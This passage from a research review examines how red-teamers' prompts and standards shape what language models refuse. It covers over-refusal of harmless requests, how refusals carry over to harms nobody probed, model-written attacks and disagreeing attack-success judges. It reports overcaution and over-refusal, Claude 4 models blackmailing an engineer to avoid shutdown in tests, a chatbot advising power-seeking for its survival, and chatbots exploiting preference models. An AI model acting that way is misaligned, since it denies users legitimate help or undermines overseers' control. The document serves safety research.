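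Bai and colleagues partly fixed the exaggerated answers by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This decision by the developers changed how often the chatbot refused, without changing any attacks or flags. The team recommended that workers in future projects choose the best reply. Anthropic later turned to Constitutional AI, in which a model revises harmful replies according to written principles.

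For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues also retrained their models roughly weekly and added 22,000 new helpfulness comparisons from conversations with them to this training set, but they added no new red-team comparisons. The final chatbot therefore still learned what to refuse from attacks on much weaker versions. It did not seem to improve during training at telling better replies from worse ones in held-out red-team comparisons, which the researchers attribute to the large share of helpfulness prompts.

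### Testing the trained chatbots

Red-team data changed the models' behaviour. Bai and colleagues report that chatbots trained only for helpfulness were far easier to red-team than those trained on both helpfulness and red-team data. Workers also judged the combined models much less harmful. This comparison is the most direct evidence that the flags mattered, because it covers training with and without them. But it treats all the red-team data as one block, so it can't show whether attacks about burglary taught the model to refuse burglary in particular.

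Ganguli and colleagues then compared the four types of chatbot using the workers' ratings of their own success and a harmlessness score. The harmlessness score was the lowest score the preference model gave to any of the chatbot's replies in a conversation.

RLHF models became harder to attack, as measured by the harmlessness score, as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while the other three types showed no clear trend with size. Rejection sampling was the most effective method overall, although RLHF matched it at the largest size. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, which surprised the researchers because the same prompt had reduced offensive language in earlier tests. With every method, the models still gave some very harmful replies.

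Rejection sampling seems to have worked largely by selecting evasive replies. Ganguli and colleagues describe the replies as harmless mainly because they were evasive. If a chatbot refuses 10% of the time, a batch of 16 replies will contain at least one refusal about 81% of the time. In those cases, the worker will see a refusal if the preference model ranks refusals first, even though the underlying chatbot has not changed.

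The workers' ratings also showed that chatbots using rejection sampling were hard to attack successfully, but showed no clear trend with model size for any type of chatbot, including those trained with RLHF. This difference matters because the harmlessness score is partly circular. The preference model that produces the score learned from red-teamers' flags, and Anthropic then trained the RLHF models to maximise that score. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this training makes the RLHF models' good scores unsurprising.

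The result still has some value despite the circularity, because workers wrote new attacks for these tests. The RLHF models had at least learned to earn high scores in conversations outside their training data. But a high score means that a reply resembles replies that workers had preferred, and a chatbot can learn to exploit a preference model's mistakes. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They trained chatbots against one model and checked them with the other. The two models agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the one used for training gave noticeably higher scores than the one used for checking.

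Workers' ratings avoid that problem, but they are noisy, as the low agreement between red-teamers and reviewers showed. This noise could have hidden a modest improvement with model size. Larger RLHF models may also have become better at satisfying the preference model without becoming much harder to attack.

Neither measure can detect a harm that nobody tried. The two halves of Bai and colleagues' data came from the same pool of workers, so they would share most of their gaps. The researchers accept that both preference models could fail in the same way. Ganguli and colleagues' testers had the same open-ended instructions as the people whose flags had trained the preference model, and many were presumably the same people. If none of them asked about wills, a chatbot that helped someone cheat an elderly father could have scored very well on both measures.

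## How far refusals spread beyond the harms that were probed

In experiments, refusals have spread far beyond the harms that were probed, but unevenly, and they have also spread to many harmless requests. The red-teamers' choice of attacks would hardly matter if refusals spread perfectly to harms that nobody probed. Testing how far they spread requires using requests from outside the red-team data.

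### Refusing harmless requests

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* tested what models learn from the HH dataset by training three small, older language models on it: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. The auditors chose older models because they had not had extensive safety training, so any refusals they learned would come from the HH data. The auditors first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then trained it directly on the comparisons using Rafailov and colleagues' method.

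The auditors prepared three versions of the data. The full version kept everything, and the helpful-only version left out the red-team comparisons. The filtered version left out every comparison whose prompt contained any of the 50 words for groups of people that the auditors had counted in the dataset.

They tested the nine resulting models on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to reveal over-refusal. The safe prompts can contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Each model wrote 25 short replies to every prompt, and a program counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal.

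| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
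| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The models trained only on helpfulness almost never refused, so the refusals in the other rows must come from the red-team comparisons. Models trained on those comparisons also refused some unsafe prompts that Anthropic's workers had not written, although each model trained on the full data still failed to refuse at least 37% of the time. Refusals also made up between 16% and 34% of replies to safe prompts.

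The filtered data were meant to test whether models had come to associate certain groups with harm. With those comparisons filtered out, GPT-2 and OPT refused fewer safe prompts, while Pythia refused slightly more. But GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe prompts, by about the same amount. The gap between its refusal rates on safe and unsafe prompts, which measures how well it distinguishes them, fell only slightly, from 27.5 points with the full data to 26 with the filtered data. Pythia's gap shrank by about six points, and OPT's grew by about one. Filtering seems to have made GPT-2 refuse less in general without making it any better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

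A second test gives the clearest sign that refusals are associated with particular groups. The auditors inserted each of the 50 group words into each of the 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, which gave 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Training on the filtered data lowered the rate for almost every word.

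This roughly matches the counts of these words in the data, where terms such as "young" appear more often in friendly conversations about helpfulness. A red-teamer who writes attacks about Hispanic people, perhaps to expose prejudice against them, may therefore help produce a chatbot that won't answer ordinary questions about them, which the red-teamer probably never intended.

### How much of this is really refusal

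Searching for set phrases is a crude way to count refusals. The auditors noticed that training on the full data made models more likely to give unhelpful replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". A search for "I'm sorry" would count that reply as a refusal if it didn't contain the word "so". "Sorry" appeared in 20% of the replies from GPT-2 trained on the full data, but in 0.1% of those from the helpful-only version. The auditors think the model learned to reply this way from the many preferred replies in the red-team data that failed to answer.

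Some of the 33.7% could therefore be apologies for not understanding the prompt, which also leave the user without an answer but don't reflect anything the model has learned about harm. Confusion is a poor explanation for the gap between safe and unsafe prompts, though, because a confused model should apologise about equally often for both.

The effect of the filtering is also hard to interpret. Filtering shrank the training set by about 4%, and the auditors did not train a model on data with a random 4% removed. The smaller size alone would probably not lower refusals by ten points. But the comparisons that mention Muslims or Jews include many attempts to get racist replies, so filtering removed many of those attempts along with the words. The refusal rates could have fallen because of either loss.

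The differences between groups come only from prompts about discrimination, so they might be smaller for questions about recipes or travel. The models are also tiny by current standards, and a more capable model should be better at identifying harmless questions.

Over-refusal has nevertheless persisted in later models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, found that the instruction tuning that lowered attack success rates also made models refuse benign prompts more often. The study's training data include harmless prompts, each with a helpful answer as the preferred reply and an unnecessary refusal as the rejected one. When a model does not over-refuse on its own, the researchers make it produce a refusal to use as the rejected reply.

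Red-teamers have little reason to supply harmless prompts that look dangerous, because their task is to make a chatbot misbehave. Developers have to add these prompts from elsewhere, which gives them much of the say over how far refusals spread, even when they let red-teamers choose which harms to probe.

### Training on one harm and testing on another

Researchers can deliberately leave a harm out of training to test whether refusals spread to harms that nobody probed. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, using Mistral 7B, a small model they had first trained only to be helpful. They then trained it on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half good replies to harmful requests.

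In the broad version, the harmful requests covered weapons, cybercrime, harassment, misinformation and other crimes. Two narrow versions had the same number of harmful requests, but one covered only harassment and the other only illegal acts. The models therefore differed only in which harms their safety training covered.

The researchers wanted to keep chemical and biological harms out of the harassment model's prompts, and misinformation out of the illegal-acts model's prompts. They used two other models, Claude and Gemini, to check 700 candidate harassment prompts and 700 candidate illegal-acts prompts. They found and removed two harassment prompts with chemical or biological content, and found no misinformation in the illegal-acts prompts.

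A much larger model wrote the good replies by criticising and revising harmful ones according to a written set of principles. Del Pinal and colleagues used four sets, based on consequences, duties, virtues, and deference to humans, and trained a broad and two narrow models with each. They tested all twelve on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with five replies to each request and Claude as the judge. This table gives the percentage of harmful replies, averaged over the four sets of principles:

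| Harm requested | No safety training | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98 | 10 | 39 | 9 |
| Cybercrime | 89 | 12 | 32 | 15 |
| Harassment | 86 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Illegal acts | 93 | 7 | 16 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 91 | 9 | 27 | 20 |
| Other harmful content | 96 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| All | 92 | 9 | 25 | 13 |

Training on harassment alone cut harmful replies about chemical and biological subjects from 98% to 39%, without a single example on those subjects. Broad training cut them to 10%. The spread can be expressed as the share of broad training's benefit that narrow training achieved:

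Spread = (rate before − rate after narrow training) ÷ (rate before − rate after broad training)

Harassment to chemical and biological harms: (98 − 39) ÷ (98 − 10) ≈ 0.67

Illegal acts to misinformation: (91 − 20) ÷ (91 − 9) ≈ 0.87

A spread of 1 would mean that it didn't matter which harms the training examples covered, and a spread of 0 would mean that a model refused only what it had seen. These results are much closer to 1, which counts against the strongest version of the agenda-setting claim. But the harassment model still gave harmful answers about chemical and biological subjects four times as often as the broad model, and few people would consider two thirds of the protection good enough for weapons.

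How far refusals spread also depends on which harms a model is trained to refuse, and they seem to spread most easily between similar harms. The model trained on illegal acts did as well on chemical and biological requests as the broad model. The researchers had checked its training prompts only for misinformation, so some may have been about drugs or explosives. One published example from the chemical and biological test is a question about where to buy party drugs, which is fairly close to ordinary crime.

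Anthropic's red-teamers produced something more like the broad set, with many attacks about theft, drugs, bombs and hacking as well as racist language. Refusals trained on their data would probably extend to many harms they never tried, such as malicious code, which is similar to hacking. They may not extend as easily to requests for help pressuring a parent over a will, which can sound like ordinary family advice and contain none of the vocabulary of crime.

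The choice of principles also mattered. Among the models trained only on harassment, the rate of harmful replies about misinformation ranged from 9% with virtue-based principles to 52% with deference-based ones. The training requests were identical, so the difference came from the replies. This difference is larger than the one between broad and harassment-only training under any single set of principles, so in this case the choice of principles affected an unprobed harm more than the choice of requests did.

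### Reasons to expect less spread from real red-team data

Del Pinal and colleagues left HarmBench's copyright category out of their results because even their broad models did badly on it. They suspect that their training prompts had no good examples about copyright, though they also consider that the principles may handle it poorly. If the missing examples are to blame, refusals failed to spread to a kind of harm that nobody had probed, and this omission makes the spread look better than it was. Anthropic's red-teamers also did not uncover copyright harms.

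The training replies were also unusually good. Each was a clear refusal, often with a reason, such as that ruining a colleague's reputation treats them merely as a means. Few of the preferred replies in the HH data were proper refusals, and a model that mainly learns to choose the less harmful of two bad answers learns less that applies to new subjects.

The experiment was also limited to one small model and only 42 chemical and biological requests. All the safety requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score, although the 500 helpful examples in each training set make such blanket refusal less likely.

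*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) may explain why refusals spread. It argues that models produce different types of harmful replies through one shared mechanism. To test this, the researchers use requests about one harm to choose which of a model's parameters to remove, then measure the model's replies to requests about another. As in the Mistral experiment, they check by hand that the two sets of requests do not overlap.

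If harmful replies share a mechanism, training a model against insults could also weaken its ability to give advice about bombs. But the same paper tests separately whether a model can recognise a harmful request and whether it refuses. A model might be able to refuse to help exploit an old man, yet fail to recognise that it should refuse a question about his will.

Researchers could measure the spread directly by removing every comparison about theft from the HH dataset. This would be roughly 3,400 of the 42,000 comparisons if they have the same mix of topics as the transcripts. The researchers would then train one model on the remaining data and another on the dataset with the same number of comparisons removed at random. If both models refused requests about theft equally often, red-teamers did not need to ask about theft for models to learn to refuse those requests. The auditors' filtering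 came close to this experiment, but it selected comparisons by the words in their prompts and did not compare the result with random removal.

### When the data leave out a group

The Mistral experiment tested whether refusals spread between quite different harms. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) looked at more similar harms, hatred of one group and hatred of another. They built a set of 43,961 attacks meant to elicit hateful text about 16 minority groups, with close to 2,000 attacks per group in each language (English or Portuguese). They ran the attacks on 14 models and measured the defence rate, the share of attacks that failed.

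Within a single model, the defence rate varied by up to 42% depending on the group targeted. On average across the models, English attacks on Black people failed 12 percentage points more often than attacks in general, while those on disabled people failed 8 points less often. Larger models did not reliably narrow these gaps. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the overall defence rate rose from 2% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 16% for a 32-billion-parameter one. But the larger model stopped 31% of attacks on Black people, and only 7% of those on people with mental disabilities and 8% of those on people with physical disabilities.

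Brito and colleagues conclude that models memorise protections for particular groups, especially those prominent in American public debate. This would be a strong case of agenda-setting, in which models learn to protect the groups that people think to test. The evidence that protection differs between groups is stronger than the evidence for why, because the study measured the models' replies and did not trace them to training data. The attacks also started from different hateful statements for each group, so the statements about disability may have been harder to recognise as hateful.

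To see whether training could fix the problem, the researchers trained a Llama model with about one billion parameters on pairs of replies, teaching it to prefer a refusal by Google's Gemini to its own harmful answer. They left every attack on Native Americans out of the training data, but the model's defence rate on those attacks still rose from 32% to 73%.

A model can therefore learn to refuse hatred of a group that its safety training never mentioned, provided that the training covers enough other groups. The result does not show how much leaving out Native Americans affected the rate, because the researchers give no comparable figure for a model whose training included them. The omission hardly mattered if including them would have raised the rate to only 75%, but it mattered a lot if the rate would have reached 95%.

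Brito and colleagues acknowledge that they also had no harmless prompts to test with. The 73% could therefore partly reflect a general tendency to refuse anything that mentions a minority. GPT-2 refused 92% of harmless questions about African Americans, which suggests that better protection for a group can come with less help for people who ask about it.

### Refusals across 44 topics

The models in these training experiments were small, and each learned from a single dataset. Released chatbots have had far more varied safety training, and comparing their refusals topic by topic shows where that training left gaps. An ordinary collection of harmful requests is poorly suited to this comparison, because a high overall refusal rate may only mean that the collection contains many requests of the kind models refuse.

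Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, found that fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were overrepresented in ten earlier collections, while self-harm appeared less than a third as often as fraud. They built a balanced set of 440 requests, ten on each of 44 topics, and gave it to 56 models. They trained a small model on human judgments to detect whether each reply gave substantial help.

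Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 helped with fewer than 10% of the requests, GPT-4o with 30%, and several Mistral models with more than half. On average, the 56 models helped with only 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. Most models readily gave legal advice, which some developers consider too risky, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every such request. On 41 of the 44 topics, at least one model refused all ten requests, so models can be trained to refuse requests on nearly all the topics.

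Child-related crimes fit the agenda-setting claim poorly, because counting crowdworkers' attacks would not have predicted how often models refused requests on this topic. Child abuse was one of the less common tags in the sample of Anthropic's attacks, yet it belongs to one of the topics that models refused most. The refusals may have spread from other harms, or developers may have added their own data on a subject they considered especially serious.

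Some of the differences follow developers' stated policies. Most earlier OpenAI models refused more than half of the requests for advice on adult topics. GPT-4o answered most of them, but refused every request to write sexually explicit material. This matches the guidelines OpenAI published in May 2024, which allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica. If refusals spread only because subjects are similar, GPT-4o should have treated these two alike, so OpenAI apparently managed to limit the spread as it intended.

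How often models help also varies between versions from the same developer. The largest Llama 2 model helped with 12% of the requests and its Llama 3 successor with 35%, while Google's models went from 33% with Gemini Pro to 7% with Gemini 1.5. Changes this large within a year or so more likely reflect company decisions than a change in what red-teamers thought of, though the benchmark results don't show which was the cause.

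With ten requests per topic, one extra refusal moves a model's score on that topic by ten percentage points, so small differences mean little. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may refuse quite different things. Even after refusal training, a model that refuses a harmful request in plain English may comply when the request is phrased unusually or written in a less common language.

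A balanced benchmark can have the same gaps as the data it is meant to check. Xie and colleagues took their topics from the ten earlier collections and revised the list until every request fitted a topic. A harm missing from all ten collections could easily be missing from the 44 topics too. A model that coaches people in manipulating their parents would score no worse on such a benchmark unless one of the 440 requests happened to be about something similar.

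### Teaching reasons instead of examples

Safety training for one kind of situation can also fail to carry over to another. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly when acting as agents in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that this was largely due to gaps in safety training rather than to training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.

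Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools and could not act. The researchers hypothesize that where safety training covers too little, a model falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes many stories about AIs that turn against people. This supports the agenda-setting claim in one respect, because a gap in coverage led to a failure. But the developer created that gap by choosing the format, and red-teamers who could only chat with the model could not fill it, however inventive they were.

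Kutasov and colleagues tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of their tests. Training it on about 10,000 cases that closely resembled the tests, in all of which the model behaved well, only lowered the rate to 15%. Using similar cases in which the model's responses also discussed its values and ethics lowered it to about 3%, and roughly tripling the amount of text lowered it to about 1%.

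They got the same improvement from a very different dataset that had 1/28 as much text. In these conversations, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gave careful advice. The model never faced a dilemma of its own and had no tools. A daughter who asks how to secure her father's house for herself would be much like those users, so data like this might prepare a chatbot for her question even if nobody had listed wills as a harm.

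The quality of the replies seems to have mattered more than the choice of situations. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The model misbehaved in 19% of the tests when that step was left out, but in only 2% when the step that improved the users' questions was left out. In open-ended red-teaming, the effort goes into the questions, which people invent, while a fairly weak model supplies the answers.

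The preference model was little help with this gap. When the researchers used its scores to pick training examples from the test-like cases, the result was even worse than the 15% they got with another model as the judge. They believe its scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in this setting, as one would expect if it had never been trained on comparisons about such situations.

Training on cases like the tests also failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A red-teaming programme could likewise overestimate a chatbot's safety by testing it on the same kinds of attack it was trained on.

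These results give the agenda-setting claim mixed support. They suggest that a model trained on examples alone learns to behave well mostly in situations like those examples, so the people who choose them have considerable influence. A model that also learns the reasons seems to depend less on which examples it sees, which would shift influence from the red-teamers to the people who write the principles and the model replies. However, the tests measured what Claude did as an agent, and refusing a user's request may not work in quite the same way.

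Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment in a post about research plans, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment on the particular methods Kutasov and colleagues used. But Lindsey studies Anthropic's newer models, whereas Kutasov's team mostly tested older ones. If Lindsey is right about refusals too, the choice of which harms to probe will continue to matter a great deal.

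Better training methods may make refusals spread further, but somebody may still need to notice a problem first. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten known failures one at a time, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks, and develop training methods for each. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

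All ten failures already had public benchmarks, which the agents used to measure their progress. An agent could perhaps train a chatbot to stop helping people take advantage of their parents, but only after someone had thought to test for it.

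## How red-teamers' prompts and standards were reused

When a team publishes its red-team data, others can train models on the prompts, show them to a language model as examples for writing new attacks, or build the team's idea of harm into an automatic judge. The 324 people who attacked Anthropic's chatbots in 2021 and 2022 may therefore have influenced what many other models refuse.

### Who used the HH dataset

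*Beyond the Safety Bundle* counted more than 1,000 papers that cited the work introducing the HH dataset, and more than 200 models trained on the dataset. The model count comes from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, so it leaves out private models and any whose makers did not record their training data. HH was still popular in June 2026, when a Hugging Face listing showed 39,100 downloads, about five times as many as for Nvidia's newer Aegis 2.0 safety dataset. The site's download count normally covers one month and can include repeated downloads by the same person or program.

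The red-teamers had less influence than these numbers suggest. About 73% of the HH dataset is about helpfulness, and people may use that part alone. The auditors also surveyed 100 of the papers citing the dataset that Google Scholar ranked most relevant, and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data as a benchmark for methods of training on human preferences, or cited it as background. Researchers testing such methods need a large set of comparisons, but the subject of those comparisons hardly matters, and many of the resulting models probably never had any users.

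The dataset helped spread the idea of a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Half of the 100 papers mention this trade-off, and they treat it as a necessary part of making models safe. The auditors blame much of it on oversimplified goals and poor data. Their criticism is reasonable, since a chatbot that refuses harmless questions about Hispanic people becomes less helpful without making anyone safer.

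Other researchers reused the attacks as test material. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 public safety datasets released up to December 2024. Of the 59 from 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. One of the reviewed datasets, QHarm, comes entirely from the harmless part of the HH data. If a developer trained a model on the HH dataset and tested it on QHarm, the test would have the same gaps as the training data.

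Reuse is harder to trace in commercial models. Röttger and colleagues checked the release documents of 29 leading models in July 2024 and found that three reported results on Anthropic's red-team transcripts, which tied with two other datasets as the third most used. But of the 16 releases that reported any safety results, 11 relied at least partly on undisclosed company data, and the review did not cover what the companies used for training.

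### Attacks written by a model

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had a language model, rather than human red-teamers, write attacks on a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. For their main test, they gave this model the opening "List of questions to ask someone" and let it continue. It wrote 500,000 questions without seeing any human attacks, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply.

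The standard for "offensive", however, came from earlier crowdworkers. The researchers trained their classifier on Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, so people who had tried to get offensive replies from a much smaller bot in 2020 helped decide which of the 500,000 replies counted as failures.

Only smaller parts of the project used crowdworkers' attacks as seeds, meaning examples for the model to imitate. In one, Perez and colleagues took 20 offensive questions from the Facebook data and replaced the group mentioned in each with a placeholder. They showed the model five of these at a time until it had written 100,000 new questions with the same placeholder. From a list of 31 groups, the model also generated 10,000 names to fill the placeholder, including Jainists, Sufi Muslims, gnomes and people who like brunch. This greatly widened the range of groups, but the seeds still limited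 the test to offensive questions about a group.

Machine-written questions uncovered things that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most likely to appear in an offensive reply, 37 never occurred in the Facebook data. The model's questions were also less often offensive themselves. When it wrote without examples, 2.3% of its questions were offensive, compared with 36% of the crowdworkers' opening questions. But when the researchers trained the model to draw out as many offensive replies as possible, its questions became repetitive. The most successful version got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". For example, it asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

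The researchers still had to think of other kinds of harm and ways to detect them, even though a model could write thousands of attacks. To test whether the chatbot gave out phone numbers, they wrote a new opening that led the model to ask for them, then searched the replies for digits in the right format. They found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies.

### Constitutional AI kept the prompts

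In December 2022, Anthropic replaced the red-teamers' flags with a model's judgments. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that relies on short written principles, 16 for each of its two stages. Several of these researchers had also worked on the HH dataset.

A red-teamer's prompt might ask how to get an ageing father to change his will. In the first stage, a chatbot trained only to be helpful answers the question. The researchers then tell it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle, such as pointing out anything unethical or illegal, and to rewrite the answer. They repeat this four times and train another model to imitate the rewritten answers.

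In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a separate model estimates which better fits a principle. These estimates replace the red-teamers' flags as training data for the preference model. Reinforcement learning then works as before.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* states that the model "received no human data on harmlessness", but this is true only of the judgments, since crowdworkers wrote some of the prompts. Bai and colleagues used 42,496 prompts written by crowdworkers while red-teaming and 140,335 generated by a language model. For reinforcement learning, they added 491,142 more generated prompts. According to *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a follow-up from Anthropic, the model that generated red-team prompts worked from examples the crowdworkers had written.

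Replacing the flags changes what a model learns from each prompt, but the set of prompts stays the same. If no prompt leads to an answer about wills, even a clear principle against exploiting frail people has no direct effect on such answers. The model might apply what it learned about other kinds of exploitation, but that depends on how broadly its training generalizes.

Constitutional AI may have made red-teamers' choice of topics more important, even though they no longer decided which reply was better. In the HH data, red-teamers could cover a topic and still teach the model the wrong lesson, because both replies were often bad. With Constitutional AI, the first rewrite almost always removed most of the harmful content, so a prompt was much more likely to produce a good example.

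### How far generated prompts widen the selection

The full set contains about 15 generated prompts for every human one. The more closely the model copies its examples, the less the generated prompts broaden the selection.

Kidnapping made up about 0.4% of the transcripts. If the human prompts had the same mix of topics, about 170 of the 42,496 would concern kidnapping. Suppose every generated prompt took its topic from a randomly chosen human one:

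Generated prompts about kidnapping ≈ 0.004 × 631,477 ≈ 2,500

The model would see far more examples of kidnapping, which should help, but kidnapping would still make up 0.4% of the total, and a topic with no human prompts would still have no examples.

Language models don't copy this exactly. After seeing one prompt about stealing from a neighbour and another about a family quarrel, a model might well write one about a father's will. Sorting the generated prompts by topic would show how often this happens.

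The follow-up to Constitutional AI tried to widen the range of questions more deliberately. To discourage chatbots from expressing traits such as a desire for power or self-preservation, the researchers started with 44 example questions about five traits. They then gave a language model the names of other traits, without examples, and had it write questions about those too. This produced 97,706 questions. Naming a problem lets a model write about problems its examples don't cover, but a person or another model still has to supply the name.

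### Did the original prompts leave a gap?

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* also compared chatbots whose preference models had learned from different prompts. One preference model learned about harm from the usual red-team prompts, where a model chose the better reply by the original principles. Another learned from the new questions about AI traits, where the choice followed a single principle, to do what is best for humanity. Both also learned from the same number of human comparisons about helpfulness. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot against each preference model, with identical prompts, a quarter of them about traits.

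The chatbot whose preference model was trained on red-team prompts did not adequately learn to avoid the traits, even though its own training included questions about them. This fits the idea that a preference model gives poor guidance on subjects missing from its comparisons. But the two preference models also used different principles, so the prompts may not fully explain the result.

The scoring is also open to question. A preference model trained specifically to penalise these traits scored the answers, and the researchers chose 65 questions that an earlier chatbot had repeatedly answered badly. In one, the user asked what the chatbot would do to keep something essential to its survival. The chatbot trained the usual way suggested hiding it, making allies and building up power, but it may have taken the question as a request for advice.

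In a narrower comparison, the choice of questions made a difference even though the written principle stayed the same. A preference model trained on questions about many traits was consistently better at recognising harmful replies in crowdworkers' data than one trained on questions about only five.

Another result in the same paper suggests that red-team prompts are less important. The largest preference model trained on the broad set of trait questions, without red-team prompts, was better at detecting ordinary harmful replies than a model of the same size trained on human flags. Crowdworkers also judged the chatbot trained with the trait questions and helpfulness data to be nearly as harmless as the one trained the usual way. Training on questions about power and survival apparently also helped the models deal with insults and crime.

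That weakens the claim that red-teamers must probe a harm before a model can learn to refuse it. But a quarter of the reinforcement learning prompts for both chatbots still came from the red-team collection, so red-teamers' prompts remained relevant. The single principle also seemed to work well only in the largest model tested, which had 175 billion parameters.

### Standards built into judges

Bai and colleagues also used red-teamers' judgments to test Constitutional AI. They trained a model to predict the success ratings, from 0 to 4, that red-teamers had given their own attacks, then used it to score replies to 64 hand-picked prompts. The harmlessness training no longer used the flags, but the evaluation still used workers' opinions of what counted as a successful attack.

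Most automatic judges take their standards from elsewhere, and the people who use them often don't say what those standards are. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five (6.6%) developed their own definition of harm, while 23 (30.3%) gave none. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, and 18 left the definition to the model that judged the replies. Fifty-three papers (69.7%) took their list of harms to test from an existing taxonomy, and only four proposed their own.

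To see whether the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues gave eight judges from these papers the same 1,040 replies, half from a Llama 2 model and half from a Llama 3 model. The requests came from AdvBench, the dataset that the reviewed papers reused most often. The first author also labelled every reply by hand. Attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and both extremes came from the Llama 3 replies:

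| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A researcher using the HarmBench classifier would conclude that Llama 2 was easier to attack, while one using OpenAI's moderation tool would conclude that it was harder. The human labels showed no significant difference. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap found by OpenAI's tool remained statistically significant.

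Part of this disagreement reflects different standards. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 replies that the human annotator counted as successful attacks, and 14 of those 16 involved misinformation, such as fake news. The annotator counted fake news as harmful if it could plausibly cause harm, whereas the classifier is meant to count only unambiguous examples of what was requested. OpenAI's tool has no misinformation category.

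Other disagreements were plain mistakes. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human annotator did not count, and 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool processed only the reply, and a refusal can contain words like "bomb".

Even with a single judge, the success rate can depend heavily on the cutoff. One judge scored each reply from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Both cutoffs are defensible, but a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell which one the researchers used.

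The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies and accepted 10, disagreeing only on the other 112. They also agreed that one of the study's two attack methods was far more effective than the other. The choice of judge matters most when successful attacks are rare or models perform similarly, which is often the case in comparisons of well-defended chatbots. The human labels are not a final authority either, because they came from one person who sometimes lacked the knowledge to check a claim.

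Perez and colleagues' classifier learned directly from crowdworkers' labels, but a judge's standard can also come from a company's list of prohibited content or a researcher's written instructions. Whoever wrote the list or instructions then has more influence than any red-teamer over what counts as harm. The evidence above therefore doesn't show that crowdworkers' standards dominate modern judges.

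### Why practitioners reuse prompts and judges

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, 12 who had created red-team datasets and 10 who had reused them. Those who reused datasets rarely challenged their definitions of harm, although one removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels didn't match their own understanding of copyright violation.

People who reuse a dataset also choose what to keep from it. One practitioner took mostly requests for illegal advice from AdvBench because they seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Sampling can therefore remove topics that the original data covered. Another practitioner found that BeaverTails, a dataset with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, largely repeated the same actions in different words.

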